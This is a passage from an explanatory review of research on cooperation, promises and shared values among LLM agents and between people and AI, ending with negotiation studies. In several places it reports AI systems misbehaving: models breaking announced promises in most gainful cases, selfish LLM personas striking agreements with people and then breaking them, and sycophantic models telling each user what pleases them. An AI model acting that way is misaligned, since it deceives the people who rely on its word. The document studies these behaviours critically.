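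In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran the same game with the same four models, but in some trials they replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" but always hunted hares. Without this program, all four agents hunted the stag in 77 per cent of rounds. With it, that could not happen, because one of the four always hunted hares.

The other three agents chose the stag 98 per cent of the time in the first round, 43 per cent in the second and 38 per cent in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points a round, compared with 8.0 in groups without a liar. They would have earned 3 points a round by ignoring the messages and hunting hares.

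Mixtral and DeepSeek stopped hunting the stag for good in all 32 of their trials with the liar, while Qwen and Llama did so in only 5 of 28. Qwen and Llama scored lower because they kept hunting it, earning 0.45 points a round compared with 2.42 for the other two. In the last round of one trial, Qwen chose the stag again even though its written reasoning included the fact that one player had hunted hares every time. The reasoning described the group's friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust.

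The liar earned 3 points a round, the same as it would have earned by announcing "hare". A selfish agent would have no reason to lie in this game, so the experiment is better seen as a test of sabotage. An agent that gained from lying might lie more selectively and be harder to spot.

El Mir and colleagues also tested agents that could see only their two neighbours' messages. When told about this limit, the agents chose the stag 35 per cent of the time, even though none was programmed to lie. When they weren't told, they chose it every time. This fits the theory of common knowledge, since an agent told that some messages are hidden can't be sure what the others have seen.

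However, the two versions differed in other ways. The open version also prompted agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The silent version left out the number of players. The leading prompt in the open version may explain part of the drop.

### More cooperation and less welfare

Messages can raise cooperation in a social dilemma and still leave the players worse off. Madmoun and Lahlou also had groups of four agents play a public goods game with a stated length of ten rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. Contributing a token left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. After seeing the contributions, an agent could spend a token to take 3 from another player.

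One-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. If nobody had contributed or punished anyone, each player would have finished with 200. The second and fourth rows below are calculated from the rules.

| Average per player over ten rounds | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens contributed | 48% | 71% |
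| Payoff if nobody had punished | 257.6 | 285.2 |
| Actual payoff | 184.4 | 127.5 |
| Lost to punishment | 73.2 | 157.7 |

On these figures, the extra contributions gained each player 27.6 tokens, and the extra punishment took away 84.5. Madmoun and Lahlou write that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. But exploitation can't explain the lower average, because it only moves tokens between players, while each act of punishment destroys at least four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target.

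Messages may have led to more punishment because agents treated a small contribution after a friendly message as a broken promise. This explanation is a guess, but the agents did sometimes punish small shortfalls. In a related run without messages, a DeepSeek agent recommended in its reasoning punishing a player who had contributed 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15.

The payoff figures have a problem, though. In another version of the game, each token in the pot paid every player one token. Messages raised contributions to 100 per cent, and the reported average payoff was 480.0. Ten rounds of full contributions without punishment should have paid 800, while six rounds would have paid exactly 480.

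If the games with messages lasted only six rounds, the 127.5 tokens in the first version work out to 21.3 a round, compared with 18.4 without messages. Messages would then have made the players slightly better off, but punishment would still have cancelled most of the benefit, since contributions of 71 per cent are worth 28.5 tokens a round if nobody punishes. The reported loss from messages is therefore uncertain, but in either case the contribution rate is a poor measure of welfare.

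The version with the higher return also isn't a social dilemma, because contributors get their whole token back. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated this version with three OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, and contributions rose from 0 to 100 per cent. This shows that messages can coordinate agents when they lose nothing by cooperating, but it is little evidence about cooperation that requires a sacrifice.

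### Steadier play in small models

Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. They had 19,200 pairs of agents play ten rounds each, using four small models. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (where a player would rather cooperate alone than have both defect) and harmony (where cooperating is better whatever the other player does). In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

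Exchanging messages cut the agents' rate of switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent, and they mostly settled on cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices rose from 59 to 82 per cent, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 points a round. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points. Payoffs also rose in the other three games, by between 0.56 and 1.04 points.

Much of this improvement came from agents switching actions less often. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of the agents running on Qwen and 83.2 per cent of those on Granite changed their action in every round. They did this even in harmony, where an agent never has a reason to defect. For the other two models, Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and raised payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by less than 0.15 points.

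The researchers also described each game in six ways, for example as a business deal or a matter of international relations. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon, in games described as social or team interactions.

To find out what in the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games but showed the agent different text. Irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and grass made Falcon's choices more stable, by about as much as its partner's real message did. The real message stabilised Qwen's choices more than the irrelevant sentences did.

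In another replay, the partner's message was either "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round" or a statement that it would put its own score first. The researchers also varied whether the partner had just cooperated or defected. After the partner had cooperated, the mutual-benefit message produced less expected switching than the selfish one, by 3 percentage points in Qwen, 40 in Falcon, and amounts in between in the other two models. After the partner had defected, the mutual-benefit message produced more expected switching than the selfish one in all four models, by 1 to 24 points.

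One possible reading is that the agents relied on talk of mutual benefit when it matched what the partner had just done, and behaved less steadily when it didn't. Lorè and colleagues don't commit to this reading. Their measure of steadiness can't show whether the message made agents more cooperative, because an agent that always defects is as steady as one that always cooperates.

### Promises the models didn't make

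In a stag hunt, a player does best to keep its word if the others believe it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly in games where a player can gain by breaking its word. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its private choice. On average, the models departed from their own announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. In games with two options, they did so in more than 70 per cent of the cases where they could gain from it.

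The overall figure may understate how trustworthy the models are. The researchers assigned the announcements and covered every possible combination, including foolish ones. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. If everyone has announced that they are going, a player who stays home breaks a promise but harms nobody.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one of its own. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people seem to feel bound by promises because they chose to make them, and these models hadn't chosen theirs. When the models departed from an announcement, their written reasoning mostly didn't mention the departure, which might mean that they never treated the announcement as a promise.

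Still, the result is consistent with the theory of cheap talk, and the students in Barcelona also broke most of their promises in a prisoner's dilemma. Contracts avoid the problem of broken promises by changing the payoffs. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents in social dilemmas, includes contracts in which players agree on payments that depend on each player's actions.

### Disclosed values

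Longer messages let agents argue about what they want as well as announce what they will do. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents could attack each other or stay at peace, and public messages reduced war overall. Among GPT-5 Mini's messages, 37.0 per cent appealed to trust and 16.5 per cent argued that peace would be better for the group, which comes close to pointing out a common interest. But 48.6 per cent of GPT-5's messages talked of dominance or of striking first. Because the agents chose their own words, the study can't show that appeals to a common interest caused the fall in war.

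*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) comes closer to testing shared values. The researchers used prompts to assign values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list to pairs of agents, had them talk, and asked each to rate how much it trusted the other and how close it felt to it. Pairs with more similar values tended to give higher ratings in every language and conversation task tested.

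The agents gave up nothing by rating each other highly, so this study measured attitudes rather than cooperation. The pattern could also come from the models' training text, in which people often like those who resemble them. An agent can write what a trusting person would write and still defect in the next game.

Most of the game experiments couldn't have tested disclosed values because they showed every agent the full payoffs. A proper test would hide the payoffs and could give each agent a private description of what its user cares about, as in the example of the two researchers choosing a problem. Some pairs of agents could disclose these values, some could state only their plans, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The experimenters would measure how much each agent gave up for the other. They could run the test in a stag hunt and again in a prisoner's dilemma, where disclosure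 should help less.

### Training on opposed values

Models can also learn to look for agreement between conflicting values. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on 1,100 invented dilemmas, using 25 pairs of opposed personas. One persona might want to cut costs and the other to maximise quality.

1. Two copies of the model receive a dilemma and one persona each. Only the first copy learns from the exercise.
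2. They discuss the dilemma for up to seven turns. After each turn, another model judges whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they agree, the first copy writes up the solution, and the judge gives it a score from 0 to 5 for how well it promotes "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. If they don't agree, the score is 0.
4. The program repeats this eight times for each dilemma, then makes the kinds of dialogue that led to better scores more likely.

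During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91 to 97 per cent, and the copies needed fewer turns. GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training, then compared solutions to new dilemmas that the models had generated with some randomness in their output. In comparisons where the order of the answers didn't affect its choice, it chose the negotiation-trained model's solution over the original model's 63.0 per cent of the time, and over that of a model trained on the same goal without negotiation 72.8 per cent of the time.

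The scoring rewards agreement, whether or not the agreed plan deals with the conflict. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. In one test dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposed guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily, which would satisfy both personas if it worked but leaves the dilemma unresolved if the client refuses.

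The two copies also shared an aim, since both were instructed to increase Collective Agency. The experiment had no version without this aim, so it can't show how much the aim helped. Unlike agents that bargain over a price on their users' behalf, neither copy had anything to lose by conceding.

### The same rules for everyone

In this research, a constitution is a list of written rules that agents read before they act. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) compared four constitutions in a simulated world of 36 squares. Six agents in two teams gathered wood, stone and gems for their team's building project. They could also send messages, steal from each other and attack. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had delivered the least, so at most two agents could be left after turn 40, the last.

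The researchers scored each society with a "stability" measure:

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is how much of the two projects the teams completed, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict is the number of attacks and thefts, scaled so that ten or more count as 1. Negative scores become 0. Since at most two of the six agents can remain at the end, the highest possible score is 0.6. Social actions in the table are messages and gifts.

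| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard, look after yourself | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution came from an automated search that started from the sabotage rules. Over 30 rounds, a language model reviewed how a constitution had performed and proposed changes, and the program kept the versions that scored well. The final version has seven rules in order of priority. The first is to deliver any resource the team needs immediately, and another allows broadcasts only about rich finds.

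Kumar and colleagues think the specific rules made agents predictable, so that they could coordinate without talking. A simpler explanation is that an agent could do only one thing per turn, so each message took a turn away from work. In one case, an agent following the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules was carrying wood that its team needed. It cited honesty in its reasoning and announced where it had found the wood instead of delivering it. In the stag hunt, agents could send a word without giving up anything. The two results are therefore compatible, because talking helped when it took nothing away from other work and the agents needed reassurance, but was wasteful when it took time from a task they already knew how to do.

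The societies with stability scores of 0.249 and 0.556 had the same survival and the same lack of conflict, so the whole gap comes from productivity. The researchers report that the ranking holds under other weights, but this follows from the equal survival and conflict. The search optimised the evolved rules for this score in this small world, while the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules are general principles, so the comparison doesn't show that specific rules would do better elsewhere.

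The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the published rules. Agents gather one unit a turn and have at most 180 turns in total, but completing 91 per cent of both projects takes about 273 units. Either the simulation worked differently from the description or it measured productivity in some other way.

All six agents had the same constitution in every condition, including the ones that did badly, so the experiment compared good rules with bad ones and can't show whether sharing the rules helped. The rule "Deliver what you carry", for example, would make an agent more productive even if no other agent followed it. To test sharing, researchers could give everyone in some groups the same effective constitution and divide other groups between two equally effective ones. Sharing should matter most for rules that work only if everyone follows the same one, such as a rule about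 which side to pass on in a corridor.

de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, don't test it either, despite the title. Their constitution restricts a single language model that designs campaigns to persuade 80 simulated agents to cooperate. It bans appeals to fear and misleading claims, for example. The 80 agents are equations that make cooperation more likely as exposure to the campaigns grows, and they never read the constitution. Cooperation was 77 per cent with the full set of restrictions and 87 per cent without any, largely because the restrictions reduced exposure.

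A follow-up experiment gave agents opposing rules, but its scoring makes the result hard to interpret. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) put three agents with cooperative rules and three with free-riding rules into the same public goods game. A program revised the two constitutions in turn, 30 times. The cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free riders' from 0.177 to 0.782, which might suggest that groups with opposed principles can learn to cooperate.

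However, the score rewarded each group for how fully the players used the common pot, penalised free riding within the group, and gave no credit for tokens an agent kept for itself. The program therefore favoured rules that made the free riders contribute, so the two groups' scores were likely to converge. When the researchers instead rewarded the free riders' rules for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators' score averaged 0.198.

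## People and AI agents learning what they have in common

Suppose Maria shares the work in the park with a robot instead of Tom. She may be confident that the robot will do its half and still feel little guilt about leaving it to work alone. Learning that its makers built it to look after parks might then make her no more likely to do her own half.

Most experiments on cooperation between people and machines have varied whether the machine can send messages or whether people know it is a machine. Researchers seldom tell people what the machine values.

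### Machines that send messages

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built a program called S# that exchanges simple messages with people during a repeated game. It doesn't use a language model. It starts with a set of ready-made strategies, such as following a fair plan and punishing a partner who departs from it.

1. The program estimates what each strategy could earn and sets aside those that fall short of the payoff it currently aims for.
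2. If its partner has proposed a plan, it keeps only the strategies that fit the proposal. If none fit, it ignores the proposal.
3. It picks one of the remaining strategies, plays it for several rounds, and sends messages from a fixed list that match it, such as a proposal or a threat.
4. It adjusts its target to what it has earned and starts again.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies with 220 people and 472 games. In the third, 66 people played three games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the algorithm S#. When players could send messages, the rate of mutual cooperation doubled, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either of these pairs. The researchers attribute this to S# usually doing what it said it would and rarely stopping cooperation once it began, while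 many people broke their word or defected. According to a follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to win people's cooperation when it can't use words.

The messages described what S# planned to do but not its general goals. The study is therefore evidence about promises and plans more than about shared values.

### Knowing that the partner is a machine

In 2019, *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, tested how knowing whether a partner is a person or a machine affects cooperation. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, about half of them with another person and half with S++, the version of S# that doesn't send messages. They told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest, so they could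 separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what people were told.

People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the program and 41 per cent with another person. But they cooperated less when they believed that their partner was a program, whether or not it was. Telling people truthfully that they were playing with a program lowered their cooperation by about 10 percentage points. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after accounting for how often the partner had cooperated. Another 190 people read that players do better if they treat the program like a human, and they behaved much like those who hadn't read this.

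*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Jurgis Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human, but still cooperated with it less. They also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI, which may partly explain the difference.

Letting Tom down lowered Maria's payoff by 1.5, which was enough to make her a conditional cooperator. If letting the robot down lowers it by only 0.8, she gets 2.2 by staying at home while the robot works and 2 by joining it, so she stays at home even when she is certain that it will do its share. Telling her that the robot cares about the park would not change her choice, because it would only raise her already high expectation that the robot will work.

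*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* concludes that people do not exploit cooperative machines in every culture. A meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), found no significant difference in how much trust people's actions showed toward human and artificial partners.

### Language models as partners

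Language models can hold a conversation instead of choosing from a list of phrases. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in every round. The players exchanged two rounds of messages before each choice and knew whether they were playing with people or machines. The researchers gave the LLM agents one of three personas. A "cooperative" agent aimed to help its human partner, a "selfish" one pursued its own interest, and a "fair" one balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

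People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, and significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. The low rate with selfish agents is unsurprising, since they mostly defected. But the cooperative agents always kept their promises, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than people. Even so, participants disagreed about whether others would repay these agents' kindness or exploit it.

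The cooperative agents came closest to sharing their partners' interests, but their partners didn't cooperate with them more, as calculations about altruism predict. Because partners changed every round, an agent also couldn't retaliate against someone who had exploited it.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. That comparison mixes agents with different personas, so it doesn't show that an agent would gain by breaking its word.

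Anwar and Georgalos let people play repeatedly with the same partner. Their 234 participants knew when they were playing with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. In each round, each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

These rules give even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 150 points each. Someone who defects from the start, against a partner who cooperates once and then always defects, can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points.

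| Partner | Chat | Laboratory | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | Birmingham | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | Lancaster | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | Lancaster | 83.2% |
| Another participant | Before every round | Birmingham | 69.0% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 89 per cent of games with or without a chat, so the chat mainly changed what people did. Its main effect was probably to show people how the model was already going to play. In the chats before the first round, one in five of the participants' statements gave an explicit rule for playing. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

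The evidence comparing human and AI partners is weaker. Participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this gap was of borderline significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The two groups also came from different universities, and people had 120 seconds to chat with the model but only 40 with each other. The participants who chatted with the model and those who played it without chatting also came from different universities, though a difference between two groups of British students is unlikely to explain a jump of over 35 points. No human pairs played without a chat, so the experiment can't show whether people treat machines worse when they can't talk to them.

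### Agreement about how to treat machines

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether someone cooperated was how much cooperation they expected from other participants. It might therefore help to tell people what others think about cooperating with machines, as Bursztyn and colleagues told Saudi husbands what other men thought about women working outside the home.

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people in all, and the last two tried this. In the game, a "helper" can share money equally with a "beneficiary" who has none. A "trustor" sees what the helper did and decides how much of their own money to send the helper. The researchers triple that amount, and the helper chooses how much to return. Either the helper or the beneficiary can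 be a bot.

Without any information about other people's views, 86 per cent of helpers shared with a person and 59 per cent with a bot. Sharing with a person also improved a helper's reputation more than sharing with a bot did. Trustors sent 68 per cent of their money to a helper who had shared with a person and 14 per cent to one who hadn't, a gap of 54 points. When the beneficiary was a bot, the figures were 63 and 27 per cent, a gap of 36 points. The gap was smaller mostly because trustors were more lenient towards helpers who had refused to share with a bot.

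Participants underestimated how many others thought that helpers should share. In the fourth study, Makovi and colleagues told trustors that 93 per cent of people in an earlier study thought so. This raised the trust that bots gained by sharing with people, from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust that people gained by sharing with bots. In the fifth study, by contrast, trust in people who shared with bots rose from 37 to 46 points, while the effect for bots that shared wasn't clear.

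The studies' designs may explain some of this inconsistency. The fourth study compared people's decisions with their own from about a year earlier, and only about half of the original trustors returned. The fifth assigned people at random, but its analysis left out those who didn't believe the message. This seems to have removed people only from the informed groups, which ended up with 223 to 251 members, compared with about 300 in the others. The people who remained in the informed groups may therefore have been more trusting to begin with.

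The trustors risked real money, so this is better evidence of behaviour than a survey. But they learned that people agree with each other about sharing, not that people have anything in common with a bot.

### Measuring shared values

Someone has to measure what people have in common with a model before telling them about it. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) gives people and models the same questionnaire.

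1. The respondent reads about an AI assistant helping somebody, for example with healthcare in Germany. There are four topics and seven countries, which makes 28 contexts.
2. The respondent rates 56 values from Schwartz's list, such as honesty, wealth and national security, from −2 to 2, or marks them as irrelevant.
3. Each model answers eight versions of every question, and the researchers average its answers. They also average the answers of the people in each context.
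4. They turn each average into "agree" or "disagree" and compare the model with the people using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. They also measure how far apart the averages were before this step.

Shen and colleagues compared 112 people with five models. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.529 on average, and all five scored lowest in India. For example, people often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it.

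The paper codes "disagree" as 1, so under the usual formula its F1 score counts only shared rejections as successes and leaves out shared endorsements. A score of 0.529 therefore doesn't mean that people and the model agreed on 53 per cent of values. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 16, including 7 that people also reject. Their answers match on 44 values, or 79 per cent, but the score is 2 × 7/(10 + 16), or 0.54. If shared endorsements counted instead, the same answers would score 0.86.

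Respondents were also asked how far AI assistants should align with each value, not what they cared about in their own lives. Many called wealth and enjoying life irrelevant because an AI isn't human, though they may well want both for themselves. With only four people in each context, the averages are weak evidence about a country and even weaker evidence about whether one user and a model share a value.

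*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) instead converts answers to World Values Survey questions into scores on Schwartz's ten broad values. Each answer raises some scores and lowers others. This puts people and models on the same scale, but two respondents who answered differently can get the same score, because an increase from one question can cancel a decrease from another.

### Stated values and choices

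A model's choices may differ from the values it reports on a questionnaire. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses with the help of two language models. Each question offered four responses that reflected different Schwartz values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and filled in a standard values questionnaire.

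The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the gap may be noise, since people gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 per cent of the time. The wording of the prompt also affected the models' questionnaire answers more than it affected their choices. A questionnaire is still a poor guide to the advice a model will give.

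The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between models, and their average matched the human average just as closely. People differed from one another much more, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. A model can therefore match the average person almost perfectly but have little in common with a particular person, such as Maria.

Choosing one of four responses doesn't require a sacrifice either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for using multiple-choice questions and prompts that mention values, which make the tests less able to detect a gap between values and actions in open conversation.

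Developers also publish declarations of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A model can adapt its answers in a chat to please each user, so a public document has the advantage of being the same for every reader. Everyone can also check the model's behaviour against it.

But such a document records the developer's intentions, and training may not fully achieve them. A developer that wants users to rely on its declared values would need to publish results from situations where keeping to those values puts the model at a disadvantage, such as failing a task it could have completed by cheating.

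### False similarity

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to agree with whoever is using it, which researchers call sycophancy. Maria may hear from an assistant that lively playgrounds matter most in a park, while Tom hears that quiet corners do. Each would then believe that the assistant shares their values.

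Models are good enough at recognising values to do this convincingly. Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to choose the response that best reflected it. The models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when asked to answer as a person who holds the value, but no model's accuracy fell by more than 3.9 percentage points on average.

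False similarity could harm people who rely on it. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents often reached agreements with people to cooperate, and participants found their messages about as good as human ones, but the agents then frequently broke the agreements. Their persona came from written instructions, so whoever writes an agent's instructions can change what it pursues without changing how it sounds.

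Developers can train a model to give the desired answers to a questionnaire, so a questionnaire doesn't solve the problem. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) uses ratings from value surveys as training data for this purpose, though it also tests whether the effect carries over to behaviour. Once developers train for survey answers, a close match between the model's answers and a user's is weaker evidence that the model will act as the user would want.

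How much Maria should learn from an assistant's agreement depends on how likely it is to agree even if it doesn't share her view. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will favour playgrounds when it advises the council. An assistant that will favour them would certainly tell her so, but one that won't, and only says what pleases her, would also tell her so 90 per cent of the time. Hearing it should therefore raise her estimate to only about 22 per cent.

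Now suppose she sees the assistant recommend a playground to Tom, who has just said he wants peace and quiet. An assistant that favours playgrounds would do this, while one that aims to please might do it one time in ten. Her estimate that the assistant favours playgrounds should rise to about 71 per cent. Researchers can run the same check on a larger scale by comparing a model's answers to users with opposite views.

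### Trust and warranted trust

*A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On this account, shared values are useful in new situations where past experience is no guide. For example, if you and your architect both value beauty, you can trust the architect to design something beautiful.

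People seem to trust agents they see as similar to themselves. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021), 89 people teamed up with five artificial agents and gave higher trust ratings to the agents whose values they rated as closer to their own. The same people gave both ratings, so someone who simply liked an agent may have rated it highly on both.

Trust is warranted if the agent would do what the person is relying on it to do. Sharing a value doesn't guarantee this. An architect and a client may both love beauty, but the architect may be incompetent, or may find bare concrete beautiful when the client doesn't. An agent can also be reliable without sharing any values with its user, as a calculator is.

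People can have less trust in a robot that shares their values than in one that doesn't. In simulations reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a person and a robot had to weigh danger against other goals. The person's trust in a robot with different priorities stayed high while there was little danger and fell only once the danger grew. When both were extremely cautious, trust was generally low despite their matching values, because the robot's caution seemed excessive in safe conditions. Someone who judged robots only in safe conditions could therefore trust one that would take unacceptable risks in an emergency and distrust one that would behave exactly as they wanted.

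People might judge more accurately when to trust an agent if it told them where it is likely to go wrong. *A Framework of Fundamental Values for Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the ValueCompass paper, describes a study by Mehrotra and colleagues that compared kinds of explanation. People's trust was appropriate more often when the agent explicitly described possible biases in its data or algorithms than when it described its abilities or its decision process.

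## Negotiating on declared values

Two people can negotiate and still miss an arrangement that would suit them both. Suppose the council lets Maria and Tom settle three questions about the park. Each privately gives points to every possible outcome.

| Outcome | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Road through the park: open | 0 | 0 |
| Road: closed at weekends | 10 | 10 |
| Road: closed all week | 20 | 20 |
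| Playground: small | 0 | 20 |
| Playground: medium | 20 | 10 |
| Playground: large | 40 | 0 |
| Ban on music: none | 20 | 0 |
| Ban on music: mornings | 10 | 20 |
| Ban on music: all day | 0 | 40 |

Maria wants the road closed to keep her children safe, and Tom wants it closed because cars are noisy. But Tom assumes that Maria likes to drive up to the playground, and Maria assumes that Tom likes to park near his bench. They agree to close the road only at weekends, though both would prefer to close it all week. They also take the middle option on the other two questions, so each gets 40 points.

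Closing the road all week would have given them 50 points each. Trading a large playground for an all-day ban on music would have given them 60 each, because Maria cares more about the playground and Tom cares more about music.

### How often negotiators miss joint gains

The road is a compatible issue, meaning both sides want the same result. The swap is logrolling, in which each side gives way on the issues that matter less to it. People overlook both opportunities if they make the fixed-pie assumption, the belief that whatever one side gains, the other must lose.

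*The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes how the US congressman Floyd Spence reasoned during the Cold War that the Soviets would accept an arms treaty only if it was in their best interest, and that it therefore couldn't be in America's. The psychologists Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger later asked people to judge an arms reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 per cent thought it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, but only 27 per cent thought it favoured the Soviets when the interviewer implied that it came from President Reagan. A government may therefore make the other side suspicious just by being the first to propose acting on a common interest.

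Negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson ran a simulation with eight issues, on two of which both sides wanted the same outcome. Bazerman reports that 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Some of those who did agree on it thought they had beaten the other side.

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments on such failures. According to an American Political Science Association task force on negotiation in politics, the review found that in 20 per cent of cases the parties missed a deal that would have left both better off. This may be consistent with the 39 per cent figure, which counts pairs that went wrong on at least one of two issues. If pairs went wrong on each issue 22 per cent of the time, independently, 39 per cent of them would go wrong on at least one.

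False beliefs explain many but not all of these failures. Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they realise their interests are compatible.

### Learning the other side's priorities

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They did most of their learning about possible joint gains in the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Overlooking a compatible issue and overlooking a possible trade seemed to be separate errors. For example, someone who notices that Tom cares most about music could still be wrong about what he wants for the road.

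Negotiators rarely tell each other their priorities. In one experiment that the American Political Science Association task force describes, about 20 per cent offered any information about their own situation and 7 per cent asked the other side for any. But Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, found that joint outcomes improved even when only one of the two negotiators gave or asked for information.

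Thinking about the other side's interests can help too. In another experiment, a buyer would pay at most $400,000 for a service station and the owner wanted more than $500,000, so no price could satisfy both. But the owner also wanted a job after a long trip, and the buyer needed a manager. Only 39 per cent of pairs found a deal that included the job, but 76 per cent did when the researchers told buyers to imagine the owner's thoughts and purposes. Telling buyers to imagine his feelings instead raised the figure from 39 per cent to 54 per cent, which wasn't a statistically significant increase.

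Bazerman recommends making several offers at once that are equally good for the person making them. With the road closed all week, Maria could offer Tom either a large playground and an all-day ban on music, or a medium playground and no ban. Both are worth 60 points to her. Tom gets 60 from the first and 30 from the second, so he prefers the first, and Maria learns from this that he cares a great deal about quiet.

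Caring about the other person doesn't guarantee a good deal. The task force cites studies in which couples achieved smaller joint gains than other pairs, possibly because they compromised too soon. *Negotiating Deals and Settling Conflict Can Create Value for Both Sides* (De Dreu, 2014) reports a meta-analysis in which negotiators reached more mutually beneficial agreements when they cared strongly about both their own interests and the other side's. If Maria and Tom were each too polite to mention what they wanted most, they would probably end up with 40 points again.

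### Trading on moral differences

Maria and Tom gain from the swap because they have different priorities. If both had cared twice as much about the playground as about music, they could still have closed the road, but trading concessions on the playground and music would not have made both better off.

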